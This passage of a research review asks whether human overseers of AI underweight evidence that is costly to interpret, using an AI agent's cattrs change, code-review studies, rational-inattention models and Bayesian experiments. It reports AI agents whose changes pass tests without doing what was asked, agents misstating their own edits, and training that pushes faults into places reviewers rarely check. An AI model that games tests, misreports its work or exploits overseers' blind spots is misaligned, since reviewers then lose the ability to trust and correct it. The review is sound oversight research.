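# Do human overseers underweight evidence that is costly to interpret?

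## What overseers look at and why the question matters

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it for a particular task. An overseer is anyone who judges, approves, corrects or rates what the system produces. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and AI developers train their models partly on people's judgements.

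Overseers usually have some choice about what evidence to look at. They can read a fluent summary or a passing test result in seconds, while a source document or a long log can take an hour but may be the only evidence that the output is wrong. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers have studied whether people give too little weight to evidence that takes longer to interpret.

### A change that passes its tests

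Consider a developer who must approve an AI coding agent's change to cattrs, a Python library that turns dictionaries and other loose data into typed objects. The change was meant to add a mode that keeps whatever fields convert properly and reports errors for the rest. The agent's summary is clear and the tests pass. There is also a long trace of the agent's steps, actions and stated reasons. At step 8, the agent wrote that it would build a separate conversion path beside the existing one, and that this path would still respect "hooks", the functions developers use to override how the library builds a given type of object. The agent had misunderstood its own design. The new path can bypass a hook and return data that looks valid but ignores the override.

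The coding run is real and comes from *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026), but the human reviewer and the passing tests are imagined. In the study, the reviewer was a second AI agent, which tested an assumption in the message at step 8. It registered a hook that ignores its input and always returns an object holding 999, then converted the string "1" by both the old path and the new one. The old path gave 999 and the new one gave 1. A competent programmer could run the same test in a few minutes, but would first have to find one sentence among pages of command output and discarded code, and notice that it was an assumption nobody had checked.

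Better tests could sometimes have made the trace unnecessary, but another run in the same study shows how a passing suite can mislead. An agent working on FastAPI, a framework for building web services, repaired its code after a test failed, and all 11 tests in its targeted suite then passed. The code still treated an option that nobody had set as if someone had switched it off. *Building to the Test* (2026) concludes more generally that if a coding agent can run its checker during development, a passing score does not show that the agent built what the user asked for.

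Still, the quick signs have some value. According to *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), agents' descriptions of their own changes sometimes misstate the scope or claim edits that never happened, but only 1.7% of the proposed changes had a high mismatch between description and code. Trusting the summary usually works, which is a large part of why reviewers keep doing it.

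A *simple cue* is a sign that someone can read at a glance, such as length, a confident tone, a label or a passed test. *Costly evidence* bears on whether the output is good but takes time, effort or skill to interpret, which we call its *interpretation cost*. One subtle line of code can be harder to interpret than ten pages of plain prose. *Underweighting* means changing one's judgement less than the evidence warrants, using probability theory as the benchmark.

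In experiments by Luo and colleagues, AI reviewers found 23.0% of a reference list of problems when they saw only the code change and its repository, and 25.9% when they also had the full trace. They improved in only four of six set-ups. The average gain was much smaller than the cattrs case might suggest, but the reviewers read only about a tenth of the trace, so the result is weak evidence of what a reviewer would gain from reading all of it. The experiments also did not test human reviewers.

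### Where people oversee AI

The cattrs developer is in one of several positions from which people check AI systems. The decision they face and the evidence they have vary by position.

| Setting | What the overseer decides | Typical simple cues | Typical costly evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating outputs for training | Which of two answers is better, or how good one answer is | Length, tone, tidy layout | Whether the claims are true, whether the code works |
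| Checking facts | Whether a claim is true | An AI's verdict, the presence of a citation | The cited sources themselves |
| Reviewing code | Whether a change may enter the program | Summary, passed tests | The changed lines, the code around them, the trace |
| Approving an agent's actions | Whether the agent may take its next step | The agent's short description of the step | Earlier steps, the exact command, likely side effects |
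| Auditing | Whether a run or a system hides a fault or misconduct | An automated warning, or its absence | Full logs, unfamiliar code |

Mistakes in ratings have the widest effects because ratings become part of the signal that shapes a model's later behaviour, whereas a wrong approval in code review lets through one bad change. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, warn that hurried judgements can put errors into the trained system and reward behaviour that only looks good.

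In code review, the pressure comes from volume. Developers propose changes as "pull requests", which others review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote in popular public projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only AI agents reviewed many of the rest, so only about 16% had a recorded review involving a person. Some maintainers will have looked at a pull request without leaving a comment, so people looked at more than that 16%. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 57% of the developers reported being selective about what they attend to within a single change.

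Survey answers also give some reason to doubt that reviewers underweight evidence that takes more effort to interpret. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written changes. For AI-written changes, 55% said that mentally working through the critical cases would be sufficient evidence for approval, against 28.5% for human-written ones, and they trusted test coverage less. The share who would block a change while doubts remained was 44% for AI-written changes and 19% for human-written ones. If reviewers act on these answers, they rely more on the evidence that takes more effort when an AI wrote the code. But the respondents were reporting what they think they need, and a reviewer with a long queue may accept less. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi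 and Vorvoreanu, 2026), some of the 17 developers treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

People who approve an agent's actions face a different time pressure, because the agent is waiting for their answer. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write that answering well requires understanding the decision as a specialist would, guessing what could go wrong, and remembering the agent's plan and everything it has done so far. As the requests keep coming, users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve.

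Auditors have more time but more monotonous work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, expects nearly all the material that human auditors see to be harmless. AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda points out that this makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure. Auditors may also be unfamiliar with the code they are reading.

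### Three ways to miss the same fault

Suppose the developer approves the cattrs change. The developer may never have opened the trace, or may have reached step 8 and taken the agent's remark about hooks as reassurance that hooks still worked. The developer may also have understood that nobody had checked the remark and that this put the change in doubt, but approved it anyway because the clean summary and passing tests seemed to outweigh the doubt.

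In each case the visible result is an approval and a bug, so researchers cannot tell from approvals alone which of these happened. They also need to know whether the overseer opened the evidence (which a log of clicks and reading times can show), whether the overseer understood it (which they can test by asking about its content), and how much the overseer's judgement then changed. Few practical settings provide all of this information.

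The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. If overseers leave traces unopened, it may help to shorten the traces, point to the relevant step, or give people more time and a reason to use it. Those changes do little for a reader who misreads step 8 and needs more expertise, or an explanation of what a hook is and why the claim is doubtful. A reviewer who understood the problem but still let the tests outweigh it might benefit from a different way of forming the judgement, such as stating how likely a bug is before and after reading step 8.

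Strictly, only the last of these is underweighting. Leaving evidence unopened can be the right decision when reading it would take more effort than it is likely to be worth. The three also reinforce one another. A reviewer who doesn't expect to understand a trace has less reason to open it, and one who has opened several without changing any decision as a result will probably stop.

### Scalable oversight

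Scalable oversight, which some researchers call amplified oversight, refers to methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) includes two definitions that stress different difficulties. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as making good use of limited human oversight in training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Interpretation cost includes both the shortage of time in the first definition and the lack of ability in the second.

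AISI describes the usual strategy as reducing a hard judgement to easier ones that people can make reliably. An AI critic can point out flaws in an answer. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Other methods split a task into parts small enough to check. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production, so most of what researchers know about them comes from experiments.

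Oversight needs people partly for a conceptual reason. According to *Human-AI Complementarity*, nothing counts as a human value unless humans hold it, so some human input has to confirm that a system's behaviour accords with human values. In practice, too, oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", as Shi and colleagues put it. A debate or a critique can change what a person has to read and make it much easier, but someone still has to weigh evidence against an impression.

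### Human judgement as a bottleneck

AISI researchers Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that training a model to behave as people want depends on human judgement at every stage. People curate the data, state the preferences from which the model learns, audit the finished system and monitor it in use. Yet researchers have studied the psychology of these judgements surprisingly little. Meanwhile, AI systems produce ever more behaviour to check, and more of it is beyond what people can follow unaided.

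The paper names five bottlenecks in human supervision. Three of them bear on evidence that is costly to interpret, and they roughly match the three ways of missing a fault. "Limited attention and throughput" can lead an overseer to leave evidence unopened, "expertise-limited verification" can lead them to misread it, and "biased and context-sensitive judgement" would cover reading it correctly but weighing it badly. The other two are "plural and contested values" and "limited counterfactual reasoning", which is difficulty working out what would have happened otherwise. More careful reading would not by itself solve the problems these two raise.

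Reviewers' blind spots could matter more with AI than with human work, according to a further argument from AISI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that do safety research and learn from human approval. This training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents have no intent to deceive. By this argument, if reviewers in the cattrs case reward clear summaries and passing tests and rarely read traces, training will improve the summaries and test results, and faults that only the trace reveals will make up a growing share of those that remain. The mechanism requires only that reviewers' attention be predictable, but how strong the effect is in practice is an empirical question.

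AISI also paid for outside research on such questions. Its Alignment Team ran the £30 million Alignment Project, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, which announces a new research organisation founded by some of the team, including AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. The project's cognitive science agenda grew out of *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a 2019 essay in which Irving and Amanda Askell observed that a system that learns values by questioning people inherits the limits of their knowledge and reasoning. The agenda lists limited attention as one source of systematic error in training signals, and several of its questions are about how overseers allocate their attention.

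In its agenda, AISI asks whether giving raters more time to reflect helps, even though they would then produce fewer ratings. It also asks whether people can learn how long to spend on each choice. The agenda cites a result that the best policy is to decide quickly both when a choice is very easy and when it is very hard, since extra thought changes little in either case. AISI asks whether people who judge AI outputs behave this way. If they do, they are sometimes right to skip evidence. AISI also asks whether people rely on an AI assistant's help more or less than its accuracy justifies.

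The agenda notes that non-experts can judge whether an expert is trustworthy from simple cues such as tone, confidence and crispness, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI models. These cues may well be informative about human experts, but a model trained on human approval could have learned to sound confident without having the relevant knowledge. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, raises the related worry that people often stop searching once they find something good enough, and that this habit distorts the feedback developers use to train their systems.

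### Deferring to a machine

Automation researchers have a much older term for a similar failure, *automation bias*, which is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, sometimes over one's own correct judgement. *Automation complacency* means paying less attention while monitoring a machine one trusts, especially under a heavy workload. Mitchell and colleagues note that, under the EU's AI Act, overseers are expected to stay alert to automation bias.

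Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a recommendation because a machine made it. Overseers can neglect evidence that takes effort to interpret without showing this bias. For example, a developer might skim a colleague's thousand-line change and approve it based on the summary. Automation bias can also occur without neglect, as when a radiologist reads a scan correctly and then switches to the software's wrong answer. This bias leads to over-reliance, where people accept an AI's answer when it is wrong. Neglect can cause either over-reliance or under-reliance, where people reject a right answer. A reviewer under-relies on AI if they turn down a sound change because it is labeled "AI-written" and never look at the code.

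The effects of source and difficulty are hard to separate when the machine's verdict is itself the simple cue and the evidence against it is slow to read, as in most oversight of AI. An experiment can separate them by varying each independently. Singh and colleagues did so with 385 developers who had to accept or reject small code revisions, in a study that Rahman and colleagues summarise. Labelling a revision as the work of a human or an AI had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made developers accept more of the incorrect revisions. For that task, at least, the difficulty of the code mattered more than who had supposedly written it, although we can't tell from the acceptance figures alone whether the developers skipped the hard parts or read them and got them wrong.

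## When ignoring costly evidence is a mistake

A reviewer who finds a fault in a change's trace and approves the change anyway may still have weighed the evidence well. A trace can show a fault even when the change is good, and the change may have been very likely to be good in the first place. Whether the approval was a mistake depends on how often good and bad changes produce each sign, and on how bad each kind of error is.

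### A benchmark for weighing evidence

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability that an output is good divided by the probability that it is bad. Each piece of evidence has a *likelihood ratio* (LR), which is how much more probable that evidence is if the output is good than if it is bad. An ideal reasoner, or "Bayesian", starts from the odds before seeing any evidence and multiplies them by each likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each term can then carry a weight:

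$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + w_s \log LR_s + w_c \log LR_c$$

The subscript $s$ marks the simple cue and $c$ marks the costly evidence. A Bayesian gives both a weight of 1. An overseer underweights the costly evidence if $w_c$ is below 1 and ignores it if $w_c$ is 0.

In an invented example, 80% of an agent's changes are good, so the prior odds are 4 to 1. The tests pass for 95% of good changes and 60% of bad ones. The trace shows a fault in 5% of good changes and 90% of bad ones. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which raises the probability that the change is good from 0.80 to 0.86. A fault in the trace then multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.90, or 1/18, which lowers the probability to 0.26. An overseer with $w_c = 0.3$ multiplies the odds by about 0.42 instead of 1/18 and ends up at 0.73.

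Now suppose that approving a bad change causes a loss of 2 units and rejecting a good one causes a loss of 1. Approval is the better choice when the probability that the change is good is above two thirds. The Bayesian puts this probability at 0.26 and rejects the change, while the overseer puts it at 0.73 and approves it.

In this example, an overseer approves the change if $w_c$ is below about 0.40 and rejects it if $w_c$ is higher. An overseer with a weight of 0.5 would put the probability at 0.60, which is far too high, but would still reject the change, as the Bayesian does. So a study that records only approvals and rejections will miss a lot of underweighting.

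The formula also assumes that the two signals are independent given the quality of the output. Among bad changes, for instance, those that pass the tests must be just as likely to show a fault in the trace as those that fail. This could easily be false, because an agent that misunderstands how hooks work may write tests based on the same misunderstanding and a trace that reads smoothly. A clean trace would then add little to a passed test, and the formula would give a Bayesian who allowed for the overlap a $w_c$ below 1.

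People also make the opposite mistake and count shared information twice. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators with hundreds of radiologists. The AI tool outperformed about three quarters of them, yet those with access to it did about as well on average as those without. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated it as a separate source even though it often rested on the same information as their own reading. The AI's prediction was quick to use and their own reading was laborious, so this error runs against the pattern this report is about, and people evidently don't discount evidence just because it took them effort to obtain. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also find that people respond too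 little to AI predictions, mainly because they are overconfident in their own information.

### What reading the trace is worth

We can use the same numbers to calculate the value of reading the traces. Of every 2,200 changes that pass the tests, 1,900 are good and 300 are bad. Approving them all gives a loss of 600 units. A Bayesian who reads every trace rejects the 365 changes whose traces show a fault, including 95 good ones. The Bayesian approves the rest, including 30 bad ones. The total loss is 95 + 60 = 155 units, so reading reduces the loss by 445 units, or about 0.20 per change.

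Skipping the trace is rational only if reading it takes more than 0.20 units of effort. If wrongly rejecting a good change wastes two hours of somebody's work, 0.20 units is about 24 minutes. A reviewer should therefore read the trace if interpreting it would take ten minutes, but not if it would take an hour.

Reading the trace doesn't affect the decision of the overseer with $w_c = 0.3$. This person's confidence in the change is 0.73 after a faulty trace and 0.93 after a clean one, both above the threshold, so they approve it either way. If they stop opening traces, their click log will make it look as if they lack time, even though more time would make no difference.

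Reading the trace can be useless to a Bayesian too. If 96% of the agent's changes were good, a change that passed its tests but had an apparent fault in its trace would still have a 68% chance of being good, because most apparent faults would be false alarms. The Bayesian would approve the change with or without reading the trace. Leaving traces unread can therefore become the right policy as an AI system improves, provided that errors remain equally harmful and the traces get no more informative.

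### Rational inattention

Economists call this kind of deliberate neglect *rational inattention*. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) modelled people as acting on information that reaches them through a channel of limited capacity, a concept from communications engineering. Even when information is free and in plain view, people have a limited ability to process it.

*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) sets out the standard version. A person first chooses what to find out, and how precisely, then receives a noisy signal and acts on it as a Bayesian would. The person aims for the best expected outcome after subtracting the cost of information, which most models take to be proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty. The person therefore never gathers information just to distinguish between two signals that lead to the same action. In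 the paper's example, an employer whose prior opinion of an applicant is favourable or unfavourable enough learns nothing further and decides whether to hire on that opinion alone.

In another of their examples, a manager sets a price without knowing current market conditions, and the size of the response has a simple formula. The weight the manager puts on the signal is

$$\xi = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2ra^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

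where $\lambda$ is the cost of information, $r$ the stakes, $a$ how much the best price depends on market conditions, and $\sigma^2$ how uncertain those conditions are. With every quantity set to 1, the weight is 0.5. Doubling the stakes or halving the cost of information raises it to 0.75. If the cost of information doubles instead, the weight falls to zero and the manager ignores the market.

The manager's weight of 0.5 is correct for a signal this noisy, and the manager accepted the noise because reducing it would have taken too much effort. The weight would still look too low to someone who compared the manager's prices with actual market conditions, because the prices respond only half as much as they would under full information. A reviewer who skims a trace, comes away with a vague impression and adjusts only slightly could also be weighting the evidence correctly.

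Maćkowiak and colleagues think the theory best describes repeated decisions with plenty of available information, where people have had a chance to learn what is worth looking at. It is less suited to quick, new decisions, such as whether to let an unfamiliar agent run a command. They also point out that people with mistaken priors will allocate their attention badly. An overseer who wrongly believed that 96% of an agent's changes were good would not read the traces, and so would miss the evidence that could correct the belief.

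Measuring the cost of evidence by how much it reduces uncertainty ignores how hard the evidence is to interpret. By that measure, learning which of two equally likely numbers of balls is on a screen costs the same whether the numbers are 49 and 51 or 10 and 90, but Maćkowiak and colleagues note that people find the first pair much harder to tell apart. A subtle fault in code is more like the first pair, because reviewers may need a long time to answer a single yes-or-no question about it. A realistic model therefore has to include the difficulty of interpreting evidence as well as the amount of information gained.

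A simple cue can also change how much checking people do. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) studies a rational person who receives AI advice before deciding how much more information to gather, and judges the quality of the final decision separately from the effort that went into it. The paper proves that when there are only two possible states, advice can't make decisions worse on average, even though it may reduce checking, but that with three or more states it can. In its example, a clinician is deciding whether to treat a patient for whom treatment could be harmful, mildly useful or very useful. Without advice, the clinician orders tests. Some advice makes the clinician confident enough to stop testing, and the treatment decisions get worse on average. The paper also finds cases where making the advice easier to interpret lowers the quality of decisions.

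Real outputs can fail in many ways, so the two-state guarantee probably gives overseers little reassurance. A passing test suite might show that a change works in ordinary use but discourage the reviewer from looking for a security hole.

### Neglect in a crowd of investors

Models of financial markets ask what happens when some people in a group overlook public information. In Hirshleifer and Teoh (2002), in *Limited Attention, Information Disclosure, and Financial Reporting*, a fraction $f$ of investors miss some feature of a company's situation, such as a cost that appears only in a footnote. Otherwise they reason as Bayesians. The rest take everything into account. The market price is then a weighted average of the two groups' valuations:

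$$\text{price} = \kappa \times \text{inattentive valuation} + (1-\kappa) \times \text{attentive valuation}$$

If both groups see the share as equally risky, $\kappa$ equals $f$. For example, if 40% of investors miss the footnote and value a share at 100, while the rest value it at 90, the price is 94. If the inattentive investors also thought the share half as risky as the others did (measured by variance), they would trade more aggressively and the price would be nearly 96.

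Hirshleifer and Teoh explain that the attentive investors stop selling before the price falls to 90 because betting against the error is risky and they dislike risk. The inattentive investors see a price of 94 as a bargain and buy. The result also depends on the inattentive investors not asking why the price is lower than their own valuation. Hirshleifer and Teoh defend this assumption by arguing that people who overlook something usually don't know that they have, or may think the other investors are wrong.

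The model predicts that the form of a disclosure affects prices even when its content doesn't change. If companies disclose employees' stock options without counting them as an expense, investors will overvalue the shares, and companies that granted more options will later have lower returns. The model also predicts that companies will choose the presentation that makes them look best. But letting companies report earnings with unusual items taken out can still bring prices closer to the true value, even though it makes investors too optimistic on average.

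Peng and Xiong (2005), in *Investor Attention, Overconfidence and Category Learning*, assume instead that a typical investor can process only so much information in each period and divides this capacity as well as possible. In their model, a company's dividends depend on the market, its sector and the company itself. News about the market or a sector is relevant to many holdings, so the investor attends to it first. If capacity is very tight, the investor ignores company news completely. Peng and Xiong call this "category learning". They also assume that the investor is biased and overestimates the precision of the information that does get processed.

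The combination predicts that investors neglect company news and overreact to market and sector news, which makes share prices move together more than the companies' fortunes do. Where a sector's prices move together less, the model implies that investors are paying more attention to individual companies. It predicts that they overreact more to company news in those sectors, and that any public signal they still ignore has less predictive power. An overseer who learns how reliable an AI model is in general, and judges each output by that reputation, would resemble an investor who follows market and sector news but neglects company news.

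Other models assume that people receive the information but give it the wrong weight. Hirshleifer and Teoh contrast their approach with Fischer and Verrecchia's, in which "heuristic traders" react too strongly or too weakly to a signal. In the footnote example, if every investor reads about the cost but takes only 6 off the valuation instead of 10, the price is again 94. This is one reason researchers cannot tell from stock prices alone which mistake investors are making.

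Individual decisions are more informative than averages. If 70 of 100 overseers reviewing the change with the faulty trace never open the trace and the other 30 weigh it correctly, the average weight is 0.3 and 30 overseers reject the change. If all 100 read the trace but give it a weight of 0.3, the average is the same but nobody rejects the change.

### Who bears the cost of a missed fault

So far, the overseer has borne all the losses from mistakes, but other people usually bear most of them. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example bears only a tenth of the losses, as an employee might if users suffer most of the damage. Reading the trace is still worth 0.20 units to everyone together, but only 0.02 to the reviewer. If the effort of reading is equivalent to losing 0.05 units, the reviewer skips it, and everyone together is 0.15 worse off. Whether an overseer gives evidence too little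 attention therefore depends on whose losses are counted. An overseer who reasons correctly can give it enough attention for their own purposes but far too little for everyone's.

Even someone who knows that the AI's advice is worse than their own judgement may have reason to accept it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive the condition. A person who is right with probability $P_H$ when working alone accepts advice that is right with probability $P_{AI}$ whenever

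$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

where $\lambda$ is the effort of working alone, $\gamma$ the reward for being right and $\beta$ the penalty for being wrong. If the effort costs 0.3, the reward is 1 and the penalty is 2, someone who is right 85% of the time will accept advice that is right only 76% of the time. The allowance shrinks as effort falls or the stakes rise, and disappears only when effort costs nothing.

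The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on what they call the "human-AI contracting paradox": as an AI becomes more reliable, an employer must pay people more to keep checking its work, because they will nearly always find nothing wrong. A firm may then put off adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures without human review, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

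Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give a more general model. The AI errs with probability $p$. A reviewer who exerts effort $e$ catches an error with probability $q(e)$, so the final output is correct with probability $1 - p(1 - q(e))$. The employer cannot see effort and pays for correct outputs. In the simplest case, $q(e) = e$ and the effort is equivalent to losing $e^2/2$ in pay. A reviewer who earns $R$ for each correct output then chooses $e = Rp$. For the reviewer to catch half of the errors, the employer must pay 2.5 per correct output if the AI errs 20% of the time, but 50 if it errs 1% of the time. Most of that pay is for answers the AI would have got right anyway.

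Yin and colleagues prove that when pay is proportional to accuracy and the reviewer is indifferent to risk, the payment needed to sustain any given level of effort grows at least as fast as $1/p$. Under more elaborate schemes that still depend only on accuracy, the necessary payment also grows without limit as errors become rarer.

An employer would not always want reviewers to sustain the same effort as errors become rarer, though. If each missed error costs the firm a fixed amount, checking also becomes less valuable, and some decline in vigilance is efficient. The paradox does harm when rare errors are serious enough that checking is still worthwhile. Employers can't simply charge a reviewer for a disaster, and in the model of Yin and colleagues, pay can never fall below zero.

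Yin and colleagues propose planting errors as a remedy. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks and pays the reviewer a bonus for each one corrected. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the reviewer in the simple case again catches half of the errors, however reliable the AI otherwise is. The expected bonus is only 0.25 per task. For this to work in code review, the planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as natural ones. Otherwise reviewers could learn what planted errors look like and collect the bonus without reading the traces.

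Misjudging the AI can widen the gap between what a worker does and what the employer wants. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), workers choose between taking more care over each project and completing more projects. Their choice can differ from what the firm wants even if they judge the AI accurately, because the firm pays to run it. If they overrate the AI, they cut back on care too much, and over some range of AI capability, a better AI lowers the combined performance of worker and AI. Underrating the AI slows the gains from better AI but doesn't reverse them, and the extra care can even raise the firm's profit. In earlier work summarised in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, Susan Athey reached the related conclusion that a firm may do better to leave decisions to people even when the AI would decide better, because having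 the authority to decide motivates them to pay attention.

### Telling the explanations apart

Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, observes that standard choice data don't separate what people want from what they perceive. The reviewer who approves the change with the faulty trace might believe it is probably good, or might correctly put the probability that it is good at 0.26 and approve anyway. Approving would then be reasonable if approving a bad change did less than about a third as much harm as rejecting a good one.

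Researchers can better distinguish between the explanations by varying the review conditions for outputs of known quality. Four changes are especially useful because the explanations predict different responses to them.

| Change | If overseers skip evidence to save effort | If they misread it | If they understand it but underweight it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the stakes for the overseer | They read more and decide better | Little improvement, unless they misread through haste | They may read more, but the weight stays low |
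| Cut the interpretation cost | They read more and decide better | They improve if the new form is clearer | Little improvement |
| Make them read the evidence | Most of the error disappears | The error remains | The error remains |
| Ask for their belief after reading | Close to the benchmark | Wrong, along with their account of the evidence | Wrong, though they describe the evidence correctly |

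An experimenter who raises the stakes should multiply the losses from both kinds of error by the same factor. If only the loss from a bad approval rose, from 2 to 3, the approval threshold would move from 0.67 to 0.75. The overseer at 0.73 would then reject the change and seem to have stopped underweighting costly evidence, even though $w_c$ was still 0.3.

Rewards can also change behaviour in ways the experimenter did not intend. Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses with 180 people who classified distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned a bonus for any image they classified correctly without accepting the AI's answer, and another earned it only for images where the AI's confidence was low. The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved performance, but the general bonus led people to pursue it at the expense of accuracy. The result shows that over-reliance is partly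 due to incentives, but because the bonus paid people for working alone, we can infer little from it about how they weighed evidence.

Making evidence easier to interpret is informative only if the evidence itself stays the same. A short summary of a trace may omit the faulty step, or may flag it more reliably than the reader would have, and either would change the likelihood ratio. Requiring participants to read the trace can also fail, because an experimenter can keep it on the screen for five minutes without getting anyone to think about it. Questions about its content help show whether participants did think about it.

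Several causes can operate at once. Agarwal and colleagues find that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction is confident, as rational inattention would predict, and that they also give AI predictions too little weight. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* separates the sources of loss when people take advice from an AI. It compares each person with a rational decision-maker who must side with the AI equally often when the two disagree. If that decision-maker scores much better, the person's main problem is accepting the advice on the wrong occasions, and a general instruction to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not fix it.

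Asking overseers what they believe gives the most direct estimate of $w_c$. If an overseer reports 0.86 before reading the faulty trace and 0.73 afterwards, the formula gives a weight of about 0.3. But that estimate assumes the overseer can read traces reliably. Suppose the overseer expects to understand the trace only half the time, and otherwise to have a 50% chance of judging correctly whether it is faulty. A Bayesian with that expectation would move from 0.86 to 0.71, close to the 0.73 that the overseer reported. To distinguish a bias from justified doubt about one's own reading, an experimenter therefore has to measure how often the overseer interprets such evidence correctly, and compare the reported belief with a benchmark that allows for those mistakes.

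## Laboratory experiments on how people weigh complex information

To measure how much weight someone gives to a piece of evidence, a researcher has to know how strong the evidence is, and in a laboratory the researcher can set that strength in advance. Most of these experiments describe a game of chance with balls or coins, show participants some outcomes, and ask how likely a hypothesis is. The correct answer follows from probability theory. The evidence is usually on a screen or page in front of the participants, so their errors rarely come from failing to open it.

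### Strong and weak evidence

Tversky's *Decision Under Conflict* (1990) describes a series of such experiments, which he and Dale Griffin published in 1992. In one, 16 Stanford students imagined spinning a coin biased to land on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw the results of different numbers of spins and stated the probability that the coin favoured heads. The student whose answers came closest to the correct ones won $20.

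Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters. Three heads and no tails are exactly as informative as ten heads and seven tails, but the students didn't judge them to be equally informative.

| Heads and tails | Correct probability | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
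| 3 and 0 | 77% | 85% |
| 6 and 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 and 7 | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 and 0 | 88% | 92.5% |
| 11 and 6 | 88% | 64.5% |
| 19 and 14 | 88% | 60% |

A Bayesian gives evidence a weight of 1, but these answers imply a weight of about 1.4 for three straight heads and 0.2 for 19 heads against 14 tails. The students reacted to how lopsided the result was and mostly disregarded the number of spins. In a statistical fit to their answers, the proportion of heads had nearly six times as much influence as the number of spins, although the two should have counted equally. Tversky and Griffin compare this to reading a letter of recommendation and noticing how warm it is but not how well the writer knows the candidate.

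The students had both numbers but misjudged what they implied. Both are quick to read, so the students were not skipping one to save effort. People can evidently underweight evidence even when it takes little effort to read.

Two of the other experiments are relevant to how people weigh passed tests and track records. In one, half of 40 students learned that a coin had a 90% chance of favouring heads. They then saw five heads in ten spins, which is no evidence either way, so their answer should have stayed at 90%. Their median answer was 60%. In the other, 50 students saw seven heads in 12 spins and judged how likely it was that the coin was a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the only alternative was a fair coin, the correct answer was 54% and the median answer was 55%. When the alternative was a coin that lands heads 25% of the time, the correct answer rose to 95%, but the median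 answer rose only to 65%. The students had considered how well the result fitted the coin they were asked about and paid little attention to how badly it fitted the other one. A code reviewer who does the same will see that good code would pass the tests, but won't ask how often bad code would pass them too.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people infer too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence. The pattern appeared in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets. They propose that people know which way the evidence points but not exactly how far it should move them, so their responses vary less than the strength of the evidence does. In a draft of the paper, participants overreacted to evidence that should have moved a belief from 50%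 to below 60%, and they treated the very weakest evidence as twice as strong as it was. In an early version of the work, Thaler (2021) also found that people with more experience of the task or more cognitive sophistication made smaller errors in both directions.

This makes it harder to show that people underweight evidence *because* it is costly to interpret. In the worked example of the agent's code change, a passed test multiplied the odds that the change was good by about 1.6, whereas a fault in the trace divided them by 18. People with the habit that Augenblick and colleagues describe would give the passed test roughly the right weight and the fault far too little. They would seem to be neglecting costly evidence, but they would also underweight the fault if it were stated plainly at the top of the page. To find out whether difficulty itself matters, an experiment has to compare evidence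 that is easy to interpret with equally strong evidence that is hard to interpret.

### Equal strength, harder to interpret

Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2025) made that comparison in *Retractions*, using several versions of one task with 1,212 online participants. A box holds four "noise balls", two yellow and two blue, and one "truth ball", which is equally likely to be either colour. Participants see the colour of a ball drawn from the box, but not whether it is the truth ball, and the ball is put back. They then estimate the probability that the truth ball is yellow. After two draws, they receive either another draw or a check on a randomly chosen earlier one. A check that reveals a noise ball is a *retraction*, because it shows that the earlier draw gave no information about the truth ball.

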